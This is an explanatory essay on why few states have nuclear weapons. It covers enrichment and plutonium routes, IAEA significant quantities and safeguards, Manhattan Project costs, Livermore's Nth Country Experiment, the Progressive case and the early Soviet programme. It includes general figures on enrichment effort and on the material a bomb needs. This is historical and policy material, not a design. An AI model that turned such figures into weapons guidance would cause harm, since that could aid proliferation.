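# Nuclear weapons: the gap between knowing the design and having the material and industry

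## The knowledge, material and industry a nuclear weapon requires

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. A neutron that strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 can split it in two, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Reactor operators hold this chain reaction steady, but in a bomb it multiplies until the material blows itself apart, within about a millionth of a second. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the chemical evidence for fission in January 1939, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the physics within weeks. The United States dropped two fission bombs on Japan in August 1945.

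Universities have long taught the physics behind nuclear weapons, but only nine states have the weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few and dismantled them. Dozens of other countries have competent physicists and engineers but no nuclear weapons. Historians have argued for decades about why so few countries built them. Researchers who study the control of advanced AI have recently taken up this history because they also need to know whether a dangerous capability depends on something scarce that outsiders can find and count, or only on knowledge, which spreads.

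A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs the scientific principles and a workable design. It also needs fissile material that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, in practice highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, as well as the industry to make this material and a workforce that can run the plants. Its government has to decide to build the weapon and keep to that decision for years, despite the expense and objections from other states.

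Material and industry are distinct, even though industry produces the material. A group that stole enough highly enriched uranium would have the material without any industry, and a country can run an enrichment industry for decades while making only reactor fuel.

The knowledge required is also of two kinds. Explicit knowledge is written down, so anyone with access to the textbook or blueprint can copy it. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and personal contact and that documents do not convey, such as a machinist's sense that a cut is going wrong or a plant chemist's ability to tell that a batch is about to spoil. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi have argued that making nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. The Soviet and British programmes are a test of that claim.

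The government's decision is the easiest of the four requirements to overlook, because it doesn't produce a plant that can be photographed. Nuclear latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them if it chose to. Sweden and Japan are the usual examples of states that have this ability but have not decided to use it.

### Two routes to fissile material

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. These are isotopes, versions of the same element whose atoms differ in mass. Only uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb, so a builder who uses uranium has to raise its share, a process called enrichment. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, defines highly enriched uranium (HEU) as uranium containing at least 20% uranium-235. Specialists use the term "weapons-grade"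 for uranium enriched to about 90%.

Enrichment is hard because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. A plant has to rely on their difference in mass, which is little more than 1%. A single pass through a separating machine shifts the proportions only slightly, so the plant must repeat the step many times on a large amount of uranium, most of which it discards.

Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. An ideal plant would keep all 7 and remove only the other atoms.

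| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms left | Atoms removed in this step | Share of all removal done so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 1,000 | – | – |
| 4% (typical power reactor fuel) | 175 | 825 | 83% |
| 20% (threshold of HEU) | 35 | 140 | 97% |
| 60% | 12 | 23 | over 99% |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | 8 | 4 | 100% |

Enriching natural uranium to reactor fuel means removing 825 atoms, while going from 20% to 90% means removing only about 27. A state holding 20% material has therefore already done most of the work of reaching 90%, although the percentages on the left suggest the opposite.

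In real plants, some uranium-235 is lost with the discarded material, and the effort required is not exactly proportional to the number of atoms removed. The atom count somewhat overstates how much of the work comes at the start. Even so, most of the work does come early, which is why inspectors and foreign governments worry about stocks of partly enriched uranium. Much of the enrichment work on such a stock is already done, which shortens the breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Making the weapon itself takes longer.

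The other route uses plutonium, which occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors make it when a uranium-238 nucleus in the fuel captures a neutron and then turns, through two radioactive decays, into plutonium-239. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can separate them chemically, which largely avoids the difficulty of separating isotopes. Separating plutonium from used reactor fuel is called reprocessing.

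Used fuel contains fission products as well as plutonium. Many of these are highly radioactive, so workers have to carry out the chemistry by remote control behind thick shielding. The plutonium is also sparse, so a programme must irradiate and then dissolve tonnes of fuel to recover kilograms. This route therefore requires a supply of fuel, a reactor and a shielded chemical works.

Both routes overlap with civilian nuclear power. The machines that enrich uranium to 4% for a power station can enrich it further, and every power reactor that runs on uranium produces plutonium. The IAEA classes nuclear material as "direct use" if it can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. "Indirect use" material, such as natural uranium and unused ordinary reactor fuel, needs one or the other first.

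The amount of material needed for a bomb depends on the design, and the IAEA does not try to set an exact figure. Instead it uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. For uranium enriched to less than 20%, it is an amount containing 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium.

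These figures partly explain why the plants are so large. Even with perfect separation, 25 kg of uranium-235 would take about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium. The agency's figure, which allows for processing losses, is nearly three times that.

People often mistake the IAEA's significant quantity for the minimum amount of material needed for a weapon, an error Moore (2025) corrects in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. Moore also notes that the US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses half the IAEA's figure for plutonium. If the IAEA halved its own plutonium figure, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. The significant quantity is therefore partly a technical estimate and partly a reflection of what member states will pay for.

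### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs, pursued both routes at once. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, while reactors and separation works at Hanford, Washington State, made plutonium. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed and assembled the weapons. The official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson records the costs, and Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* reproduces them. The percentages below are calculated from those figures.

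| Item | Cost to the end of 1945, in millions of dollars of the time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together accounted for about 84% of the Manhattan Project's spending, and Los Alamos, the design laboratory, for about 4%. Oak Ridge had two enrichment plants that used different methods, and each cost more than six times as much as Los Alamos.

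This is strong evidence of where most of the effort lay in 1945, but it is an imperfect guide to other programmes. The Americans did not know which method of enrichment would work, so they paid for three at industrial scale. A later builder who knew which method worked could avoid that duplication. Enrichment technology has also improved. Gas centrifuges do the same job as the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge in much smaller buildings and with far less electricity.

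But the bill understates what some countries would need, because it leaves out the industry that the United States already had. Du Pont, for instance, was already a chemical company when it designed and built heavy water plants for the project. A country without chemical engineers, precision workshops or a reliable electricity supply would have to acquire those as well.

A task with a small budget can still be hard. Physicists, paper and laboratory benches cost little compared with a factory, so the extraordinary concentration of scientific talent at Los Alamos does not appear as a large sum in the accounts. The cost table therefore does not show how hard weapon design would be for an ordinary team. The United States later ran an experiment to test this.

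Brookings puts spending on the bomb through August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, compared with $64 billion for all American tanks and roughly $3.3 trillion for the whole war. The bomb therefore cost well under 1% of the American war effort. A superpower could afford that, but the same sum would have been ruinous for most other countries of the period.

The Manhattan Project required state authority as well as money. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, the federal government used wartime powers to acquire the three main sites, displacing Native American tribes, farming communities and homesteaders. Some people had 30 days to leave. A private group with the same blueprints and money could not have taken land this way.

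### The treaty and the counting of material

International efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons centre on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The text, available from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member joins as a state without nuclear weapons.

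Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help states without them make or acquire them. The other members promise not to receive or make nuclear weapons, or to seek or accept help in making them. They also agree to safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Export controls grew out of a further commitment by all members to supply fissile material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to states without nuclear weapons only where safeguards will cover the material.

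In return, the members without weapons get a promise from all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The right has mattered more in practice. The treaty does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, so a member can lawfully enrich uranium or separate plutonium, provided that the purpose is peaceful and the inspectors can see the material. Article X also lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if the state itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

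Almost every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts four states that stayed out of the treaty or left it and went on to develop nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left. The treaty's members have also struggled to agree at its review conferences. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) describes how the May 2026 conference deadlocked over Iran, after those of 2015 and 2022 had each deadlocked over another regional issue. The treaty's obligations stay in force even when a review conference fails.

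Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where it is, and IAEA inspectors mainly check that declaration. At most reactors the material comes in separate, identifiable pieces such as fuel assemblies, so inspectors can count them and confirm that nobody has altered them. Enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants are harder to check because the uranium or plutonium there is a gas, powder or liquid. Inspectors have to make their own measurements of what goes in, what comes out and what remains. Some material clings to pipes and filters, where operators can only estimate the amount. The records at these plants never balance exactly, and inspectors have to judge whether a discrepancy is ordinary measurement error or missing material.

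In its accounts, the agency also weights uranium by enrichment. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it multiplies the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment, expressed as a fraction, to get "effective kilograms". By that formula, 100 kg of uranium equals 0.16 effective kilograms at 4% enrichment, 4 at 20% and 81 at 90%.

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of HEU within a month, a goal it repeated in a report on Iran (IAEA, 2026). Checks on Iran's declared HEU stock were overdue by July 2025. There is more time to detect the diversion of low-enriched uranium, because its owner would have to enrich it further before using it in a weapon.

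The physical scale of these safeguards is modest for a system that covers most of the world. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, took nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, which help it look for anything that was never entered in the accounting records.

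Baker finds that the older inspection system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although the weapon programmes involved were exposed by other means or abandoned before they produced a bomb. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme led the IAEA to introduce the Additional Protocol in 1997, a further agreement under which a state gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Baker finds no known major failure of the system where that protocol applied. This record is encouraging, but it would not include a state that hid its work successfully.

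The protocol remains voluntary, and the IAEA's findings vary with the access it gets. For 2025, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (EEAS, 2026). It was still evaluating whether it could conclude the same for another 63 states with the protocol in force. Its findings are narrower for states that have accepted comprehensive safeguards without the protocol. For 31 such states in 2024, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use. For several Iranian facilities in 2025, it could draw no conclusion even about declared material.

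Baker gives two reasons for building the system around material. First, acquiring weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Second, uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track and therefore practical to control.

The rules treat knowledge very differently. Article IV of the treaty commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information for peaceful uses. The Additional Protocol covers research and development on enrichment, reprocessing, reactors and similar processes, but its definition excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research". A physicist can therefore study, teach and publish on fission without notifying the International Atomic Energy Agency.

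The freedom has limits. The treaty's ban on helping a state make nuclear weapons covers advice as well as hardware, export controls cover some technology and software, and governments with nuclear weapons keep their designs secret under their own laws. These rules restrict passing particular knowledge to particular people, but they do not give inspectors a way to measure how much a country's scientists already know.

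The IAEA allows for this in its planning. When it set its standard inspection schedules, it assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a form usable in a weapon, whatever else the agency knew about that state. Its estimates of how long the conversion would take also assume that the necessary workshops exist, that the state has tested its processes, and that every part of the bomb except the nuclear material is ready.

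## The Nth Country Experiment and weapon design from public sources

The IAEA plans its inspections as if any state could design a bomb. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory tested whether a few physicists could design one from published sources alone.

American intelligence analysts spent years asking which country would be the fourth to get the bomb. After France became the fourth with a test in early 1960, they began writing about an "Nth country problem", in which N could be any number. President John F. Kennedy warned in March 1963 that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government, began the Nth Country Experiment. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, has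 collected reports and correspondence about it. Government reviewers blacked out most of the technical content, so outsiders know far more about how the experiment ran than about the design it produced.

### Three physicists and a committee

The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. They worked on the experiment half-time from May 1964. Robert Selden, an Army officer who had also just finished his doctorate, joined full-time in March 1965. Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular post at the laboratory.

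None of the physicists had worked on weapons. James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapon designer, coordinated the technical correspondence and edited the laboratory's account, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967). It includes the physicists' recollections of what they had known beforehand. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, though he had taught himself some for his thesis, and he remembered an exhibit that imitated a chain reaction with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden had taken one semester of nuclear physics. At his job interview he tried to show off everything he knew about it, and thought it odd that the interviewer did not mind that he knew so little.

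Under the written rules, the physicists were to design an explosive with a "militarily significant yield", one that in small numbers would have a significant effect on a small nation's foreign relations. They could read anything unclassified and request literature searches, computing and experiments. They had to submit every request in writing to a committee of laboratory staff, which stood in for the support groups a real country would have and also replied in writing. Frank later explained in Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, that the laboratory wanted to avoid leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The committee also volunteered nothing. Frank compared it to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether the road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

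The two basic types of fission weapon are gun and implosion. The physicists chose implosion, partly because they found it a more challenging and appealing problem, though they believed they could have finished a gun design much sooner. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, the two Livermore physicists who reviewed their work, remarked that a government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem. A government in a hurry might therefore have needed less time than the experiment took.

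The physicists later divided their progress into three levels of understanding. They grasped the basic ideas early and had a first complete design by December 1965. They then began further calculations, which they expected to take a month or two, but which occupied much of the next year and led them to a quite different level of understanding. They wrote that they would have handed in the earlier design if they had known how long the work would take.

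The three men submitted their full report in December 1966. The laboratory tested the weapon on paper, and on 10 April 1967 the committee held a small party to celebrate "N = 6", since five countries already had the bomb, with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". The project took about three man-years, almost half of it spent writing the final report and other documents.

### The laboratory's verdict

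Dobson and Selden toured government agencies and laboratories with a briefing in the style of a television news programme. Dobson recalled decades later that they got a full answer only after the last performance at Livermore, when Frank told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, was not convinced by this recollection. He pointed out that it was almost the only evidence of success then available, and that "same order of magnitude" could cover a wide range. The few unredacted passages of Eby and Germain's review were less favorable. The laboratory's computer codes gave different results for two of the designers' numbers, and the reviewers thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted.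 Wellerstein guessed that the device would have yielded a few kilotons at most, if it worked at all.

The 1969 report, which became public only later, removes part of this doubt. In it, Frank told his audience that two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. An internal State Department notice likewise described "a workable nuclear weapons design". So the laboratory regarded the work as a success. The size of the explosion the design would have produced and how much luck the designers needed remain classified. Wellerstein's broader point still holds. Since 1945, the hard part of design has been having good reason to trust it, and the established nuclear powers got that confidence from test explosions. The Livermore physicists believed that their fission design was credible without a test, but they saw no way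 to say the same of a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei and needs a fission bomb to set it off.

### What the laboratory left out

Under the last operating rule, the physicists were to assume that "any material may be fabricated in any shape". The rule was meant to keep problems of manufacture and supply out of the experiment. Frank wrote that a country that wanted a small stockpile faced two major technical problems: making the nuclear material and designing the weapon. The laboratory studied only the second, and it also set aside the politics, including the treaties.

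An appendix by C. R. Henry estimated what some of the missing industry would cost. Henry judged that plutonium production would be the weapon's major expense. To make about 50 kg a year, roughly six of the IAEA's significant quantities, the country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and plants to process uranium and plutonium. Henry estimated that the plants would cost about $60 million in the prices of the time and about $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. The facility to build the weapons would need about 400 more people. Henry expected plutonium production to limit how fast weapons could be built, so the weapon facility could usually run one shift a day.

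The design took three man-years. Even a few hundred people at the plutonium plants would put in a hundred times as much labour in one year of operation, not counting the construction crews. The Manhattan Project's accounts show the same imbalance.

Both estimates in this comparison are rough. The three man-years count only the designers' own time, not that of the senior staff who answered their questions. Henry's estimate is based mostly on the advertised prices of power reactors and a document on an American plutonium plant. Those prices apply only to a country that can find a seller. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's export rules, an Nth country after 1970 would have had to build more of the plant itself or break the rules.

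### Whether any three physicists could have done it

Popular accounts draw strong conclusions from the experiment. Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003) is billed as showing that three post-docs "with no nuclear knowledge" could design a working bomb. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the three showed that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could do it.

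Frank did not believe that just any three physicists would have succeeded. He placed these three in the top quartile of American PhD physicists. Livermore was strict about whom it hired and stricter about its postdoctoral researchers, who had to have shown that they could do independent research. Many countries could find three physicists as good, but a group without a state behind it would find this harder.

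The physicists also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists did not. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, recounts that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was that "the thing went off". The bombing of Hiroshima made that secret public. The physicists could also draw on two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. Every later programme has had the same advantages, so they are no reason to doubt that the result applies to other countries.

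The laboratory's help is a better reason for doubt. The physicists could use its computers for their calculations at a time when many countries had little computing power. When they wanted an experiment done, they described it on paper and senior Livermore staff supplied the result. The staff were supposed to rely only on techniques in the open literature, but a real country would still have needed competent people to do the experiments and work out why some of them had failed.

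The physicists may also have picked up some knowledge from working inside a weapons laboratory. They recorded each possible hint, including a colleague's curious paperweight and a conversation that Dobson cut short when it turned to hydrogen bombs. They considered most of these trivial, but noticed that they learned more from an ordinary remark because the person making it knew how the weapons worked.

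Other features of the arrangement slowed them down. They put off requests because they were embarrassed by their ignorance, and they lost time composing questions and puzzling over the answers. They also could not explain and defend their ideas in front of experienced colleagues, which Frank called a vital part of the process. A national programme would have had none of these restrictions. It is hard to say whether the arrangement helped them more than it hindered them, and no one is known to have repeated the experiment with different people.

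Above all, nobody built anything. Even when a set of drawings would satisfy a reviewer, machinists and chemists still have to turn it into parts, and the designers have to respond when the parts do not behave as the drawings assume. Frank touched on this in his introduction to the briefings. He said that after the war many people had believed in some secret of the bomb that could pass to another country "on a few pieces of paper". Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, he said, but most technical people would find the transfer of "knowledge and understanding" much more difficult, and at least as important to a design programme. The National Security Archive connects this remark with the idea of tacit knowledge.

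His remark fits the three physicists' experience. The open literature quickly gave them the basic ideas, but they needed more than two years of work to reach a design they trusted, and they did not know in advance which calculations would matter. The experiment is therefore good evidence that able people can rebuild a design from public sources, given time and technical support, but much weaker evidence that those sources contain a finished design.

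### "Born secret" and the *Progressive* case

Dobson and Selden worked from library books, but the law made their notes secret as they wrote them. The Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, or its use to generate energy, unless the government has declassified the data. The act covers private citizens' work as well as government scientists', so weapons information is "born secret" whoever produces it. No other kind of American defence information has that status, according to the historian's blog *Restricted Data* (2015). The three physicists therefore needed security clearances even for their own ideas.

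The government controlled these three because it employed them. In 1979 it tried to apply the doctrine to Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who had taken a handful of undergraduate science courses. Morland had set out to discover how a hydrogen bomb works by reading public sources, interviewing people who had worked at the laboratories and discussing his ideas with physicists. He believed that secrecy led citizens to leave nuclear policy to experts. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, agreed to publish his findings.

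In February 1979 the magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March and, later that month, granted an injunction for the duration of the case. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* counts the ruling among the few in American history that have stopped a publication in advance.

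The magazine argued that Morland had collected facts any diligent person could find, and that other countries already had them or could get them. The government replied that the article also contained a core of unpublished ideas, and that public facts could become dangerous when combined. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the wartime bomb, swore in support of the government that the public literature did not contain the concepts Morland described, and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew them.

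In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) was concerned that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, and he accepted that a country would also need a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. To show that good scientists can miss a simple idea, he cited French physicists of the late 1930s who left a basic feature of the chain reaction out of their equations, an oversight that nobody else noticed for about a year. He also observed that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American success.

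Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could put that right, whereas wrongly allowing it might result in "thermonuclear annihilation". This reasoning gives weight to the size of the worst outcome but little to its probability, so it would justify almost any restriction on hydrogen bomb information. Warren was plainly uneasy about it. He first offered the two sides a panel of mediators, an idea that came from the Federation of American Scientists, and issued the injunction only when they did not agree to mediation.

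The government's case collapsed over the summer. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where the government had declassified them by mistake. Warren ruled that the mistake did not put them in the public domain. The congressional auditors' report *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979) found that reviewers had wrongly released about 6% of one group of documents that officials rechecked. Scientists at another government laboratory complained that the lawsuit had itself revealed information, since officials had in effect confirmed under oath that Morland was broadly right. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* also raises the question of whether the government leaked the secret by trying to suppress it.

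On 16 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer and amateur researcher, that contained similar information. The government asked the courts to drop the case as pointless. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

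No higher court ever ruled on whether the "born secret" doctrine is constitutional, and Congress left it in the law. The government last used it to classify privately produced information in 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### What design secrecy is worth

Erwin Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*, told the court that the country's security did not lie in an "oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy". His side argued that secrecy gave only an illusion of protection. Scientists had made a similar argument since 1945, saying that the bomb rests on facts of nature that any country with the resources can discover. The government itself had disclosed a good deal. It released an official account of the Manhattan Project within days of Hiroshima, and in 1951 it allowed a witness in the Rosenberg spy trial to outline the implosion weapon in open court.

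Wellerstein (2008) argues in *From classified to commonplace* that later history supports the sceptics. If one outsider without much scientific training could work out the idea of the hydrogen bomb, working it out cannot have been the main obstacle for governments that already had nuclear programmes. Anyone who wanted to build one still needed the materials, the staff and experience with fission weapons. No country that lacked hydrogen bombs before Morland's article developed them during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel.

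That record counts against the more alarming predictions of 1979, but it is an imperfect test because very few countries had the fission weapons they would have needed to make use of the article. Warren also made a narrower claim, that publication might save time for a country already trying to build a hydrogen bomb. The absence of new hydrogen bombs cannot show whether it would have.

The case for secrecy was stronger for the hydrogen bomb than for the fission bomb. Bethe thought the atomic bomb had involved no real secret, but that with the hydrogen bomb "we have a real secret to protect". Edward Teller, the physicist most devoted to the hydrogen bomb, spent most of a decade on ideas that did not work before he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that did in 1951. A country in Teller's position would have the material and laboratories but lack a workable design.

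For a country seeking its first fission bomb, by Henry's estimate, obtaining plutonium would determine how long the project took, and three good physicists could work on the design while others built the reactor. A stolen blueprint might therefore save some effort and prevent a few mistakes without producing the first bomb much sooner. The Department of Energy's classification office thus overstates the role of secrecy when it calls classification "the foundation of nonproliferation", since the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors rely mainly on control of the material.

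Defenders of secrecy have a better argument about old designs. In a report to Congress around the turn of the century, the Department of Energy said it had found 14,890 pages with restricted information among 948,000 pages that the government had already declassified. Some of that information was about weapon designs from the 1950s and 1960s. According to Government Executive's *Nuclear secrets mistakenly declassified* (2000), the department argued that these designs still needed protection because they were simple, which made them easier to build than modern ones and more likely to explode. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists replied that the report would do more to slow declassification than the spread of weapons.

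Which of them is right depends on who might read the documents. A government that can make plutonium can also pay for physicists, whereas a terrorist group that stole its material would avoid the expense of making it, and most of its remaining obstacles would be in design and assembly. Wellerstein observes that American officials came to see crude wartime designs as dangerous again after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when their attention moved from states to terrorists. Selden, interviewed in those years, thought that a terrorist group could certainly build a weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

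Secrecy also has drawbacks, though many of them come from withholding information that has little to do with weapon design. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) put the direct cost of the department's classification system at nearly $100 million a year. It also argued that more openness about the health effects of weapons plants and the size of the stockpile would improve public debate. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary from 1993 to 1997, was able to release a complete list of American nuclear tests and the inventories of plutonium and highly enriched uranium without publishing weapon designs.

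The National Security Archive regards fissile material as the most significant barrier to proliferation and agrees that weapon designs deserve special protection. But it has appealed against the deletions in Livermore's 1969 report because it suspects that the reviewers blacked out facts the department had already released in the earlier report.

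## The Soviet Union and Britain after 1945

The Soviet Union and Britain, the first two countries to follow the United States, each began with a description of the American plutonium bomb, unlike the three physicists at Livermore, who had to work out a design from the open literature. The Soviet Union got the description from spies and tested a bomb in August 1949. Britain got it from its scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and tested a bomb in October 1952. Both countries took longer to copy the bomb than the Americans had taken to develop it, as MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

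### What Soviet scientists knew, and when

The Soviet Union built up a strong community of physicists in the 1920s and 1930s. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, says that before the German invasion of June 1941 stopped their work, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated how little uranium a bomb would need.

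In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a secret British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet government did nothing with it for nearly a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and intelligence services, suspected a trap because the information from his British spies seemed too good. Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. The project was still small in early 1945, when Holloway estimates that it had about 1,000 people or fewer.

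The Soviet Union got the design from Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos. In June 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans would test in July and drop on Nagasaki in August, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*. Fuchs also warned of a property of reactor-made plutonium that had upset the American plans in 1944, which Soviet scientists could not have discovered themselves because they had no plutonium.

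The American government published the rest of the outline itself in August 1945, in its official account of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report, by the physicist Henry Smyth. The report disclosed that the project had produced both plutonium and enriched uranium, and described in general terms how. It left out the implosion weapon, which Fuchs had described.

By the end of the summer of 1945, the Soviet Union had the design, but its project was still mostly laboratory work. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee and made the bomb the first priority of a country that had just lost 26 or 27 million people. According to the Carnegie Corporation (1995) summary of Holloway's book, he told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like."

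### Where the four years went

The first problem was uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get any. Central Asia had undeveloped deposits, and the old mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia could not supply much. Khariton had gone to Germany with a search party after the surrender, and he and a colleague found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviet authorities learned of very large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in their zone of Germany, and most of the early programme's uranium came from Eastern Europe.

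According to official figures for 1951 cited by Holloway, more than 600,000 people worked in the programme. About 200,000 of them were in Eastern Europe, mainly mining uranium in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were prospecting or mining in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium works. These figures date from two years after the first test, so they overstate the labour behind the first bomb, but they show that about half the workforce was looking for ore or mining it.

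Kurchatov's experimental reactor achieved a chain reaction in December 1946, but the first production reactor did not work satisfactorily until the autumn of 1948, according to a timeline from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Soviet enrichment went worse and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. The hurry also did damage. *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Holloway's (2004) review of a book by Arkadii Kruglov, describes harm to the environment and neglect of workers' health and safety.

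Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss its dates. The test came within a year after the production reactor began running properly. This suggests that the supply of plutonium determined the date, though it does not prove that the rest of the weapon would have been ready sooner.

Building the weapon took more than following Fuchs's description. Khariton, who ran the design laboratory, asked for 70 people at the start, and officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The physicists knew little about mass production, and in 1948 the laboratory brought in General Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, to run that side of the work. Khariton later said that his staff had to do "all the same calculations and experiments" as the Americans, and that Fuchs's information had not substantially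 reduced the amount of experimental work.

Not all of this repetition was technically necessary. Kurchatov could not reveal where his information came from, so his scientists had to reproduce results that he could not cite. Many of them believed that another Soviet group had been working on the same problem, or credited him with remarkable intuition. Beria's distrust also led to repeated work. He once asked a scientist holding a piece of plutonium how he could know that it was plutonium. Secrecy and fear therefore account for some of the work that might otherwise seem to have been needed to acquire a skill.

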